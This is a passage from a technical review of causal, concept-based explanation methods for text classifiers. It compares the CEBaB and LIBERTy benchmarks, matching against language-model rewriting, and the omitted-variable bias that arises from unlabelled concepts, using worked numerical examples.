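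To produce the counterfactual without light sensitivity, the simulation keeps the disease and the noise the same, sets light sensitivity to 0 and recomputes everything downstream. The headache comes to 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0, which is mild. GPT-4o then writes a new post from the new list, with the same persona and template. The second patient has no light sensitivity and a milder headache, and the reference effect includes both changes.

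GPT-4o does not receive the graph or the equations. Its texts average over 300 words, much longer than the reviews in CEBaB. The three data sets together contain 3,247 pairs for testing. For each task, Toker and colleagues set aside 500 texts without counterfactuals to train the explanation methods.

### Scoring the order of the effects

Some explanation methods return importance scores on their own scales, so the distance between a score and the reference effect is meaningless. Gat and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement called order-faithfulness, under which a method should rank one concept change above another exactly when the first change has the larger true average effect, so a method that doubled every effect would still be order-faithful.

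They also proved that any method that uses only observed data, without approximating counterfactuals, can fail this requirement. The proof adds an unobserved confounder that leaves the observed texts unchanged but reverses the order of two true effects for some classifier. The method gives the same ranking in both situations, so it must be wrong in one. The proof shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are. Gat and colleagues proved that approximate counterfactuals always preserve the order, but this holds only if the approximate texts produce the right outputs on average.

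Toker and colleagues turned the requirement into a score. For one text and two possible changes, they subtract one reference effect from the other, do the same with the two estimates, and compute the fraction of entries that have the same sign in both differences. Suppose that the reference effect of worse food is (0.6, 0, −0.6), as before, and that of worse service is (0.2, 0.1, −0.3). The difference is (0.4, −0.1, −0.3). If a method estimates (0.3, 0.1, −0.4) for food and (0.1, 0, −0.1) for service, its difference is (0.2, 0.1, −0.3). The signs agree for the low and high ratings but not for the middle one, so the score is two-thirds. Averaging over texts and pairs of changes gives a number between 0 and 1, and random signs would score about 0.5.

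### Results on the simulated texts

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5 on the simulated data, and used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. They measured each method's error as the average of the three distances used in CEBaB. The table leaves out methods that match texts by their encodings, one of which scored best overall.

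| Method | Error, all data and models | Order, all data and models | Error, medical data, three trained models | Order, medical data, three trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model rewrites | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Label matching | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Matching on label probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Erasure (LEACE) | – | – | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Label matching here averages three matches and allows one label to differ if no exact match exists. Matching on label probabilities compares the concept predictors' confidence in each concept, so it always finds a match. LEACE is a newer concept erasure method that removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict the concept, in one step instead of INLP's repeated rounds.

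Toker and colleagues could run LEACE only on the medical data, where removing a concept means that the patient lacks the symptom, and only on models whose internals they could access. Its figures of 0.65 and 0.46 are therefore not comparable with the overall averages of the other methods. The last two columns average the published figures for the same data and models, so all the methods can be compared there. LEACE still comes last, though it is level with the rewrites on order.

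The rewrites had roughly half the error of label matching on CEBaB, but now they had more error than label matching, and on average they ranked the effects no better than chance. Their scores on order varied considerably. On the interviews with nurses, they scored between 0.57 and 0.71 for four of the models but 0.32 for Llama 3.1, and on the medical data they scored 0.10 for Llama.

Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the job applications and chose the one that names the confounders to hold fixed and the mediators that may change. They describe it as the best of the four, but a prompt that listed every concept did slightly better, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57 and an order score of 0.58 against 0.54. Label matching had an error of about 0.40 and an order score of about 0.71 on the same data and models, so a better choice of prompt would have narrowed the gap without closing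 it.

The researchers also ranked the concepts by their average importance to each model, which allowed them to include ConceptSHAP. ConceptSHAP ordered pairs of concepts correctly 33% to 45% of the time, depending on the data set, compared with 69% to 84% for label matching. The rewrites ordered 77% of pairs correctly on the interviews, close to label matching's 78%, but only 48% on the medical data.

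### Why rewriting did better on CEBaB

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the source of the reference texts. Crowdworkers made the smallest edit that achieved the goal, and a language model asked to change one concept does much the same, so they produce similar texts, especially when the review is short. In their view, CEBaB measures how well a model imitates human editing rather than whether it recovers a causal effect. In LIBERTy, by contrast, a matched text comes from the same equations as the reference text.

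The headache example partly supports this. The rewriting model can learn from its prompt that light sensitivity may affect headache, but not by how much. If it deletes the complaint about light and leaves the strong headache unchanged, the edit is sensible but the estimate will still be wrong. The rewriter was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and much stronger models now exist, but no model can infer the coefficients of an invented equation from a single post.

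The criticism of CEBaB goes too far. CEBaB's graph has no arrows between the four concepts. Under that graph, the right counterfactual changes one concept and nothing else, which is what the workers tried to write, so a minimal edit is a good guide to the total effect. It would be a poor guide if there were mediators.

Authorship may also have contributed, since GPT-4o wrote every original, counterfactual and candidate match in LIBERTy, while Gemini wrote the rewrites. A classifier trained on GPT-4o's prose might respond to the change of author as well as the change of concept, which would put the rewrites at a disadvantage relative to the matches.

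### Human edits and simulation as standards of truth

The main advantage of CEBaB is that diners wrote the original reviews. Its weakness is that editors know only the text and have to guess what the diner would have written. Abraham and colleagues measured the resulting variation with 176 pairs of edits in which the same review was edited twice for the same goal. Most pairs differed by at most one star in their majority rating. A one-star difference is tolerable for a change in the food, which moves the rating by 1.84 stars on average, but large compared with the 0.72 stars for a change in noise level.

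Some edit pairs also differ in more than the treated concept. One review was edited twice, once to make the ambiance negative and once to hide any opinion of it. The first edit reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and has a majority rating of one star, while the second reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and has five. In another pair, the edit with negative food calls it disgusting and "very unreasonable", which may be a complaint about the price, and the edit with no opinion of the food contains no such remark. The five people who checked each edit labelled only food, service, ambiance and noise, so they could not record a change in price. CEBaB's reference effects are therefore most doubtful for the concepts that nobody labelled.

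In a simulation, the counterfactual follows from the equations, so the reference effect is exact for the simulated world. But the equations are invented, and a language model has to express their values in words. Thirteen annotators checked samples of the texts and found 94% of the concept values in them, but only 85% in the job applications. They rated the pairs of original and counterfactual texts 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility as two versions of the same text. GPT-4o also rewrites the whole text for each counterfactual, so some sentences change for reasons unrelated to the concept. In one forum post, the rewrite that removed a mild weakness also added a remark about helping patients develop coping mechanisms.

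Toker and colleagues argue that the invented equations are harmless because the aim is to explain a classifier, not the world. That holds for the reference effects, which describe how the classifier responds to two given texts, but the methods may rank differently on reviews that people write. LIBERTy better tests whether a method handles concepts that cause one another, and CEBaB better tests whether it handles ordinary prose. Label matching beat erasure and ConceptSHAP on both, and that finding is better supported than any claim about rewriting.

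In 2023, Gat and colleagues used GPT-4 to write both the texts and the reference counterfactuals for a data set about people's positions on topics such as abortion and climate change. Their conclusions from CEBaB held on this data set, but the test is weak evidence for rewriting because one language model's rewrites were the standard for judging another's.

### Newer benchmarks and missing labels

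Other evaluations from 2026 measure different things. *CEL* (2026) compares 14 methods that search for a similar input with a different prediction. It tests them on 18 data sets, using measures such as how few features change and how realistic the new input is. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses a similar test with a language model as the observer. An explanation could pass either of these last two tests without giving the size of any concept's effect.

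In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) reuse the medical texts from LIBERTy. They have a language model propose its own concepts and then construct a causal graph of how it reaches a diagnosis. There is no correct graph to compare against, so they check how well the graph predicts the model's output and how stable the graph is.

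CEBaB and LIBERTy can be used to test estimators when some concepts have no labels, although neither was designed for this. A reference effect comes from running the classifier on two texts, so it does not depend on which labels an estimator receives. Abraham and colleagues labelled all four concepts in CEBaB, and Toker and colleagues trained predictors to label all the concepts in LIBERTy. Gao and Chen tested MCCE on CEBaB by withholding some of its concepts.

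LIBERTy's personas and templates affect the text but are unlabelled. The simulation draws them at random, so they add noise but are not correlated with any concept. Hiding the labels of one of the concepts in the causal graph from the estimator would be a more serious test. In the interviews with nurses, for example, older nurses tend to have more years of experience, and age also affects seniority directly. An estimator that had every label except age could attribute part of the effect of age to experience.

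## How an unobserved concept biases the estimate

If age is unobserved, how much of its effect ends up in the estimate for experience depends on how strongly age affects the classifier's output and how closely age and experience are correlated. For explainers that add up a contribution from each concept, the omitted-variable bias formula from econometrics gives the error exactly. To use it, a researcher must first identify which concepts lack usable labels.

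### Ways a concept can be missing

Some concepts are unobserved because nobody thought of them. Diners write about prices, parking and waiting times, but CEBaB has no labels for these. Gat and colleagues use "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food" as a toy example, with labels for food, service, noise and ambiance but none for price. Other unnamed concepts are vaguer. The five-star edit "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" contains no clear opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise. A classifier that predicts five stars for it is responding to general enthusiasm, which probably accompanies praise for all four. Feder and colleagues include only two concepts in their causal graph of news articles and note that there could be many more.

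In other cases researchers have named the concept but nobody has annotated it. Gao and Chen point out that experts and automated systems can identify different concepts in the same data, so a whole data set may lack labels for one of them. The bias is the same as for an unnamed concept but is easier to fix, because a researcher can pay annotators to label the concept or tell a language model to hold it constant when rewriting a text.

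Some texts may also lack labels. Abraham and colleagues' published counts cover 14,065 of CEBaB's 15,089 texts for food but only 9,541 for noise, so more than a third of the texts have no noise label. In 667 of the cases counted, the annotators reached no majority. Dropping the affected texts loses only precision if the gaps are random, but it leaves an unrepresentative sample if they occur mostly where a review is hard to judge. CEBaB's test data have a mild version of this problem, because Abraham and colleagues moved every group of related reviews with a split vote into the training data. The estimators are therefore tested only on the clearer cases.

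Finally, a label can be present but wrong, especially if it comes from a classifier. *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference* (2018) warns against treating such labels as the truth and handles their errors as a problem of missing data or measurement error. The errors are hard to notice when the classifier tracks a different concept that usually accompanies the right one. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) trained linear models to predict a review's opinion of the service from a language model's activations, using data in which opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time. Klein then tested them on pairs of reviews that differed only in their opinion of the food. For Qwen2.5-7B, the service score moved by 54% to 83% of the usual distance between bad-service and good-service reviews, even in linear models that were statistically equivalent to the most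 accurate one. Training on data in which opinions of food and service were unrelated cut this to between 2% and 28%. These figures rest on fewer than 90 pairs, because Klein kept only those that two language-model judges accepted as clean edits.

Measuring accuracy can't detect this mixture. For example, suppose good service and good food are coded as 1 and bad as 0, and the score is service plus half of food. Every good-service review then scores at least 1 and every bad-service review at most 0.5, so the score separates the two groups perfectly.

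In CEBaB, the label "unknown" is an observed value, because an annotator assigns it after reading a review and finding that it expresses no view on an aspect. About 62% of the noise labels are "unknown", compared with 19% of the food labels, so an analyst who treated them as missing would discard most of the data on noise. There is also no missing value to fill in, because the classifier's input is only the text, and an opinion that left no trace there cannot affect the output.

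### The formula for the bias

Let C_ob be a table with one row per text and one column per labelled concept, and let C_un be the same table for the concepts without labels. Measure each column from its average, so that the regression needs no constant. Gao and Chen assume that the classifier's logits (its raw scores before it converts them into probabilities) are an exact weighted sum of all the concepts:

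N = C_ob β_ob + C_un β_un

Here β_ob and β_un are the true weights. A researcher who has only C_ob can fit a least-squares regression, which gives

β̂_ob = (C_ob′C_ob)⁻¹ C_ob′N

The prime marks a table with its rows and columns exchanged. Substituting the weighted sum for N gives

β̂_ob = β_ob + (C_ob′C_ob)⁻¹ C_ob′C_un β_un

The last term is the bias. The factor in front of β_un contains the coefficients from regressing each hidden concept on the labelled ones. They measure how much a hidden concept changes, on average, when one labelled concept changes and the other labelled ones stay the same. Multiplying by β_un converts that change into a change in the output. Econometricians call the result omitted-variable bias, a term that *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) brings to text classification. Collecting more texts does not remove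 the bias, because the estimate converges to the biased value.

Suppose the service labels are hidden in the invented example, N = 2F + S. Eight reviews can represent the whole population. Three praise both food and service, three criticise both, one praises only the food and one praises only the service. Their scores are 3, −3, 1 and −1, respectively. C_ob is the column of eight food labels, so C_ob′C_ob is 8. Food and service agree in six reviews and disagree in two, so C_ob′C_un is 6 − 2 = 4. The bias is (4/8) × 1 = 0.5, so the regression gives food a coefficient of 2.5 instead of 2. The estimated effect of changing the food from negative to positive is therefore 5 instead of 4. CONEXP also returned 5, because a regression on a single two-valued label only compares two averages.

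The invented correlation is realistic. According to Klein's figures, about 80% of CEBaB reviews that praise the service also praise the food, and about 73% of those that criticise the service also criticise the food.

According to the formula, the hidden concept biases the estimate only if it affects the output and correlates with the treated concept. If there are several labelled concepts, the correlation that matters is the one that remains when the other labelled concepts are held fixed. Suppose the hidden concept is promptness, with a weight of 1, and it matches service in nine out of ten reviews, whatever the food is like. Promptness then has a correlation of 0.4 with food. But if service is labelled, food's coefficient is still 2, with no bias, while service's coefficient rises from 1 to 1.8.

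The reverse can happen too. Suppose that the hidden concept is an uncrowded room, again with a weight of 1, and that it is uncorrelated with food. Service is good when the restaurant is good and uncrowded, bad when it is poor and crowded, and equally likely to be good or bad otherwise. Among reviews that praise the service, every one that criticises the food comes from an uncrowded room, because a poor restaurant gives good service only when it is uncrowded. Holding service fixed therefore makes food and an uncrowded room negatively correlated, which lowers food's coefficient to 1.67.

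*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) studies the same problem for the effects of texts on readers. It distinguishes the natural effect of an attribute, which includes the effects of everything that usually accompanies it, from its isolated effect. In the invented example, the natural effect of food is 5 and the isolated effect is 4, so a regression without service labels returns the natural effect. Using Amazon reviews, Lin and colleagues simulated each review's count of "helpful" votes as a weighted sum of ten word categories, such as internet slang, plus noise. They then estimated the effect of one category at a time, giving the estimator between two and nine of the others. The estimates moved closer to the true effect as they included more categories.

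Gao and Chen do not derive the formula. They write down the gap between the true and the fitted contributions of the hidden concepts, C_un β_un − C_un β̂_un, and conclude that this residue hinders unbiased estimation of β_ob. But a hidden concept that is unrelated to the labelled ones can leave a very large residue without biasing the estimate.

### Harder cases

If a hidden concept is uncorrelated with the labelled ones, the labelled concepts keep their correct coefficients, apart from the effect of chance correlations in the sample. For example, suppose the classifier is N = 2F + S + 2.2D, where decor (D) is hidden and independent of food (F) and service (S). Chance correlations would typically shift food's coefficient by roughly 0.2 with 100 reviews, and by about 0.05 with the 1,755 reviews in CEBaB's smaller training set.

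The S-Learner, however, uses a logistic regression, and a hidden concept can distort the regression's coefficients even when that concept is independent of the observed ones. Suppose that the log-odds of a high rating are 2F + 2.2D and that decor is hidden. For reviews that praise the food, the probability of a high rating is 0.985 with good decor and 0.450 with bad decor, an average of 0.718. That average corresponds to log-odds of 0.93, so the regression gives food a coefficient of 0.93 instead of 2. The average change in probability that the S-Learner reports is still correct, at 0.435.

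A hidden concept with a positive weight lowers the estimate if it is negatively correlated with the treated concept. Restaurants with good food tend to charge more, so let P be +1 when the reviewer is happy with the price and −1 when not, with a correlation of −0.5 with food. If P has a weight of 1, food's coefficient falls to 1.5. If P has a weight of 5, the coefficient becomes −0.5, and good food appears to lower the classifier's output. The biases from two hidden concepts can also cancel out. In N = 2F + S + P with both S and P hidden, food's coefficient is 2 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, the correct value. If price and service are related only through food, adding the service labels lowers it to 1.5, so the steady improvement that Lin and colleagues saw is not guaranteed.

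When the unobserved concept is a mediator, whether the estimate is biased depends on which effect is being estimated. Suppose that in the invented example F means a quiet room and S a pleasant ambiance, and that they agree in three reviews out of four because quiet makes a room more pleasant. Making a room quiet then raises the score by 4 directly and by another 1 on average through the ambiance. Without ambiance labels, the regression returns 5, which is the correct total effect but not the direct effect. The data are identical to those in the food example, where 5 was wrong, so we need the causal graph to tell whether the extra 1 is an error.

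When concepts interact, a concept's average effect can differ from its effect on an individual review. Suppose that the classifier ignores the service when the food is bad, as in N = 2F + S + FS. Reviews that criticise the food all score −2, while those that praise it score 4 with good service and 0 with bad service. Better food therefore adds 6 points to a review that praises the service and 2 points to one that criticises it. With service hidden, a regression estimates 5 for both. Three-quarters of the reviews that criticise the food also criticise the service, so the true average effect for them is only 3.

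An interaction can cause errors even when the hidden concept is uncorrelated with the treated one. If N = FS and the two are independent, a regression on food alone gives an effect of 0, which is the correct average, but the individual effect is +2 for half of the reviews and −2 for the other half. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general example, in which a model's output depends on whether an odd or even number of independent concepts is present. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can predict the output no better than by guessing.

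Errors in a concept's labels can leave part of the bias in place or reverse it. Suppose service is labelled in the original example, N = 2F + S, but the label is wrong at random in one review out of ten. Food's coefficient is then 2.21, so about 43% of the original bias remains. If the same number of errors occur because the labelling classifier copies the food opinion when the opinions on food and service conflict, the coefficient is 1.88, which is below the true value of 2. The direction of the bias therefore cannot be inferred from the error rate alone.

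### When the ranking flips

Many users care more about which concept matters most than about the exact size of an effect. In the earlier example, N = 2F + S + 2.2D, food and decor are now labeled but service is not. The true effects are 4 for food and 4.4 for decor. The regression returns the correct 4.4 for decor but 5 for food, because service is hidden, so it wrongly ranks food above decor.

Bias reverses the estimated order of two concepts when it raises the weaker concept's estimate, relative to the stronger one's, by more than the true gap between their effects. Concepts with similar effects are therefore the most vulnerable. Abraham and colleagues found that service had a larger effect than ambiance on BERT's predictions, but by only 0.15 stars. If general enthusiasm accompanied praise for the ambiance slightly more often than praise for the service, an estimator without a label for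 enthusiasm could easily rank ambiance above service.

The theorem of Gat and colleagues on order-faithfulness rests on such a reversal. Its unfavourable half concerns methods that have only the observed texts, the classifier's outputs for them and the labels of the treated concept. With numbers from the decor example, the proof constructs a failure as follows:

1. Start with the classifier 2.2D + 2F. Decor has an effect of 4.4 and food has an effect of 4. Assume that the method ranks decor first, since otherwise it has already failed.
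2. Add a hidden concept M that always has the same value as D. For example, reviews call the evening romantic exactly when they praise the decor.
3. Replace the classifier with 1.8D + 0.4M + 2F. Because M equals D in every observed text, all the outputs stay the same.
4. The method receives the same texts, labels and outputs as before, so it still ranks decor first.
5. Changing the decor alone now raises the score by only 3.6, which is less than food's 4. The ranking is wrong.

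The same argument applies to an S-Learner with labels for every concept except M. In the omitted-variable formula, M has a coefficient of 1 on decor, and the bias is 0.4.

The published construction has a sign error. In terms of this example, the construction gives the classifier 2.6D − 0.4M + 2F, which raises decor's effect to 5.2 and does not change the order. Swapping the two signs fixes the proof, so the theorem still holds.

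Gat and colleagues also give their modified classifier the hidden concept M as an input, which they describe as a simplification. A real text classifier receives only the text, so M can affect its output only through the words. Researchers can therefore write a review that praises the decor without calling the evening romantic and run the classifier on it. Medical researchers can rarely run an equivalent test. The theorem limits only methods that never run the classifier on new texts.

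### What counts as an approximate counterfactual

The favourable half of the theorem, that approximate counterfactuals preserve the order of the effects, follows almost directly from the definition. Gat and colleagues define an approximate counterfactual as a text whose classifier output equals that of the true counterfactual plus an error that averages zero. The estimated effects therefore equal the true effects on average, so they have the same order. It is harder to find a method whose errors average zero.

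Matching can still leave the estimate biased. If service is hidden, a random match that praises the food tends to have better service than the original review, and the estimate's error averages 1. Gat and colleagues use matching to approximate counterfactuals, but matched texts do not meet their definition when a confounder is hidden. Matching also reuses existing texts and outputs, so the unfavourable half of the theorem applies to it.

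For rewriting, the zero average depends on the language model changing only the concept it is asked to change. In the decor example, suppose a model asked to improve the food also turns complaints about the service into praise in 30% of the reviews that complain about both. Three-quarters of the reviews that criticise the food also criticise the service, so the average error is 0.75 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.45. Food's estimated effect becomes 4.45, which is larger than decor's. Klein's results suggest that such side effects are common. After filtering, two language models reread edits that were only supposed to add or remove a negation, such as "not". They judged that between 12% and 22% of the edits had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text.

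Averaging over several rewrites does not remove such an error, because if most of them improve the service, their average will too. The definition is also specific to one classifier, so the same rewrites may give a faithful explanation of one classifier and a misleading explanation of another. For example, if a model's rewrites are consistently longer than the originals, the errors may average to zero for a classifier that ignores length but not for one that responds to it.

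### What the labels fail to predict

One way to check for a hidden concept is to measure how well the labelled concepts predict the classifier's output. That output is a fixed function of the text, whereas patients with identical records in a medical study can have different outcomes by chance. (For a language model that samples its answers, the answer probabilities are fixed by the text.) Whatever a regression on the labels fails to predict must therefore come from unlabelled concepts, wrong labels, or an effect that the regression's form cannot express, such as an interaction.

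Comparing the regression's predictions with the average output for each combination of labels helps to tell a regression of the wrong form from a missing or incorrect label. These averages are the best predictions that any function of the labels can make. If they predict well and the regression does not, the regression has the wrong form. If they also predict badly, something in the texts is unlabeled or mislabeled. The comparison requires many texts. CEBaB's 1,755 training reviews would give about 22 for each of the 81 combinations if they were spread evenly, which they are not. The averages also have to be tested on new texts, because the average for a combination with only one text always matches that text's output exactly.

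A set of concepts that suffices to reproduce a model's behaviour is called complete. Yeh and colleagues measure this as

completeness = (best accuracy using only the concepts − chance) / (classifier's accuracy − chance)

Finding the best accuracy requires access to the classifier's internals, because it involves training a small network that converts the concept scores into inputs for the classifier's last layers. The score also compares predictions with the correct answers, so a set of concepts that matches the classifier's accuracy could get a perfect score even if it makes mistakes on different texts than the classifier does.

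Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compare the concepts with the model's outputs instead. Their model completeness error is the root-mean-square difference between the output and the best prediction from any function of the concepts, and the concepts are complete when it is zero. In the invented example without service labels, the error is √0.75 = 0.87, for a score with a standard deviation of 2.65. Kůr and colleagues also prove an upper limit on this error for concepts that an algorithm extracts from a model's internal numbers. If a decoder can rebuild those numbers exactly from the concepts, the concepts are complete. This guarantee doesn't cover human-made labels, so a researcher who uses them has to estimate the error from data.

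The bias can be large even when the error is low. The table shows results for N = 2F + S when service is hidden and its correlation with food varies.

| Correlation of service with food | Food's coefficient (true value 2) | Share of the output's variance that food leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0% |

The more closely the hidden concept follows the labelled one, the worse the estimate and the better the fit. In the example with decor, hiding decor leaves 41% of the variance unexplained but does not bias the estimates, while hiding service leaves only 6% unexplained and reverses the ranking of food and decor. A poor fit shows that something is missing, but the estimates can be wrong even when the fit is good. In Gat and colleagues' construction, the ranking is wrong even though the fit is perfect.

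The diagnostic is even less reliable when a score mixes concepts. Suppose a classifier trained to detect good food returns F + 0.5S. Doubling that score gives exactly N = 2F + S, so this one "food" concept is complete, and service appears to have no effect. Kůr and colleagues caution that their guarantees concern only how well the concepts recover the output, and that what the concepts mean must be evaluated separately. Klein's edits provide such a check, but only for other concepts that the researcher can name. For concepts the researcher cannot name, the evidence has to come from the texts, because any concept that affects the output must leave some trace there.

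## Using the text itself to account for unlabelled concepts

An unlabelled concept can affect a text classifier's output only through the words of the text, which the analyst can see. In principle, then, the analyst can account for any such concept by holding the rest of the text fixed. This would hold a complaint about the price fixed, for example, even if the analyst had never labelled it. By contrast, a medical researcher working from hospital records may have no way of finding out which patients smoked.

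Adjusting for the text is difficult because the text also determines the treated concept. Two reviews with identical wording can't express opposite opinions of the food, so an analyst who holds the whole text fixed has no reviews to compare. The description of a text has to be loose enough for reviews with different opinions of the food to share it, but detailed enough to include a complaint about the price.

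### Overlap

Let Z be the description that the analyst holds fixed, which could be a list of labels, an encoding or every word of the text. The overlap requirement of the S-Learner, that otherwise similar texts have to differ in the treated concept, then becomes

0 < P(C = c′ | Z) < 1

for each value c′ of the treated concept that the analyst wants to compare. Otherwise the data contain no example of the output for the missing value, and a regression can only extrapolate.

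The lobster review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," and an invented one, "Bland pasta in a pretty room, and the waiter ignored us," have the same labels for service, ambiance and noise but differ in their opinion of the food. If Z consists of those three labels, the difference between the reviews' scores is a usable, if noisy, estimate of the food's effect. If Z contains every word, each review has a unique value of Z. Any review with the wording of the first praises the food with probability 1, so overlap fails.

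Leaving the words about food out of Z helps only partly, because the other words often reveal the opinion. For example, a review that ends "but we will be back" probably contains a complaint. The probability of the opinion given Z is then close to 0 or 1 but not equal to either, and the estimate depends on the few reviews whose opinion differs from the one the other words would predict.

The same failure appears in a regression. In the invented example, N = 2F + S, a review's encoding might consist of the two numbers F and S. If so, adding the encoding to a regression on the food label F duplicates that label, and any division of the weight of 2 between the two copies fits the data equally well.

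Medical statisticians often match patients on the propensity score, which is the probability of receiving a treatment given everything in the patient's record. For reviews, the equivalent is the probability that a review has the desired value of the treated concept, given its text. Gat and colleagues tested matching on this score as a baseline on CEBaB, and its average error was 0.70, worse than the 0.66 for random matches. The method probably failed because the text reveals the concept, which puts nearly every score close to 0 or 1. The candidate whose score is closest to the original's is then likely to be one whose opinion is unusually hard to read.

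### Matching on encodings

Matching on encodings is a compromise between the full text and a list of labels. It works as follows:

1. A language model, the encoder, turns each text into an encoding.
2. The analyst keeps only the candidates that have the desired value of the treated concept.
3. The analyst ranks those candidates by the cosine similarity between their encodings and the original's. This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.
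4. The estimated effect is the classifier's average output for the closest few candidates minus its output for the original.

Only the treated concept needs a label. Whether the other concepts stay the same depends on how strongly they affect the encoding.

In the invented example, the encoding is again (F, S), with ordinary distance for simplicity. A review that criticises the food and praises the service is at (−1, 1). Among the reviews that praise the food, those at (1, 1) are 2 units away and those at (1, −1) are 2.8 units away. The closest match therefore has good service, and the estimate is the correct 4, even though service is unlabelled. If the encoding also has hundreds of entries for length, vocabulary and cuisine, these may determine which review is closest. The match is then about as likely to have good service as any other review that praises the food, and the estimate moves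 towards 5, the CONEXP estimate.

### Generic and fine-tuned encoders

Toker and colleagues compared three encoders on LIBERTy, averaging the three closest matches each time. The generic encoder is a sentence encoder trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. The pretrained encoder is the language model DeBERTa without further training, and the fine-tuned encoder is DeBERTa trained further to predict the task label, such as the patient's disease. The table compares their errors and order scores with those of label matching.

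| Matching on | Error, all models | Order, all models | Error, DeBERTa | Error, Qwen 2.5 | Error, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Pretrained encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Labels for all concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The generic encoder did only slightly worse than label matching, which also used predicted labels for every other concept. On the medical data, the generic encoder did slightly better, with an error of 0.46 against 0.48. The fine-tuned encoder had the lowest error of any method in the study. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the task places texts close together when they are alike in ways that matter for the prediction.

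The fine-tuned encoder's advantage over label matching was much larger when explaining the DeBERTa classifier than when explaining GPT-4o. For DeBERTa, the encoder's error was 0.16 and its advantage was 0.22. For GPT-4o, which Toker and colleagues did not train on the simulated data, its error was 0.48 and its advantage was 0.05. The encoder is the same kind of network as the DeBERTa classifier and was trained on the same task, so the two probably respond to much the same features. Training the encoder on GPT-4o's outputs might have reduced the error, and would require only the ability to run GPT-4o.

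Fine-tuning also risks biasing the estimate, because an encoder trained to predict the output might, at the extreme, keep only the score 2F + S. A review that criticises the food and praises the service scores −1. Among reviews that praise the food, those with good service score 3 and those with bad service score 1. The closest match therefore has bad service, and the estimated effect is 2 instead of 4. Averaged over all reviews that criticise the food, the estimate is 3.5. The better the encoder predicts the output, the more it favours matches in which a change in a second concept offsets the change in the first.

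CEBaB provides some evidence of this problem. Gat and colleagues fine-tuned a sentence encoder to predict the star rating, which raised its error from 0.59 to 0.66, the same as for random matches. When they explained BERT, fine-tuning left the L2 distance almost unchanged but raised the cosine distance from 0.60 to 0.79, so the estimated effects pointed in the wrong direction more often. Averaging ten matches closed most of the gap, at 0.53 against 0.51. Toker and colleagues describe their matching results as similar to those on CEBaB, but the two studies disagree about fine-tuned encoders. In LIBERTy, the encoder's order score of 0.88 for the DeBERTa classifier shows that it did not do better simply by reporting effects close to zero.

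These scores are only indirect evidence about hidden concepts. Matching on encodings uses only the treated concept's labels, so in a sense all the other concepts were hidden from it. But Toker and colleagues did not compare any method with and without labels for a particular confounder, so the scores don't separate error due to confounding from error due to unrelated differences between texts. GPT-4o was also instructed to express every concept in the text, and an encoder will probably capture a stated age or symptom more easily than a reviewer's half-expressed irritation about the bill.

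The concept rankings hint at confounding in one case. For Qwen on the nurse interviews, the three most important concepts were gender, department and age, but the fine-tuned encoder's top three were gender, seniority and age. In the simulation, seniority depends on age, gender, race, experience and licence, so matched nurses who differ in seniority also tend to differ in those respects. This could inflate seniority's estimated effect.

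### Learning a space for matching

Instead of hoping that a ready-made encoder weighs the right things, Gat and colleagues trained one for matching. They trained it separately for each treated concept, using four sets of texts for every original review. If the original is the lobster review and the change is to positive service, the sets are:

- **Rewrites.** ChatGPT changes the service and nothing else: the waiter becomes friendly.
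- **Matches.** These are the real reviews that label matching would choose from.
- **Wrong rewrites.** ChatGPT changes a different concept, for example by deleting the praise for the decor and leaving the waiter rude.
- **Wrong matches.** These are real reviews whose other labels differ from the original's.

The encoder should place rewrites closest to the original, then matches, then wrong rewrites, with wrong matches furthest away. Four sets make six pairs, and each pair contributes one term to the training objective. With one text from each set, the term for a pair is

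loss = −log [ e^(s₊/τ) / ( e^(s₊/τ) + e^(s₋/τ) ) ]

Here s₊ is the cosine similarity between the original and the text that should be closer to it, s₋ is the cosine similarity between the original and the text that should be further away, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference. With τ = 0.1, the loss is 0.13 when s₊ = 0.8 and s₋ = 0.6, and 2.13 when the two values are swapped. Researchers call this a contrastive loss because it depends only on the difference between the two similarities.

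The objective trains the encoder both to register an unlabelled concept and to ignore it. Suppose that the original review complains about the price, which is unlabelled. A careful rewrite keeps the complaint, whereas a match may not mention the price. Ranking the rewrite above the match therefore trains the encoder to register the price. But a wrong rewrite keeps the complaint too, and ranking it below the match trains the encoder to ignore the price in favour of the labelled concepts. Gat and colleagues rank wrong rewrites above wrong matches because a rewrite also shares the original's style and syntax.

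Training requires labels for the confounding concepts as well as the treated one, because the confounders determine which reviews count as matches. Gat and colleagues used a small model to predict the confounders. When they replaced the human labels used to train this model with ChatGPT's guesses, the error did not increase. This helps with concepts that nobody has annotated, but someone must still think of them and tell ChatGPT to label them. The language model is needed only for training, since explaining a new review takes one encoding and a search.

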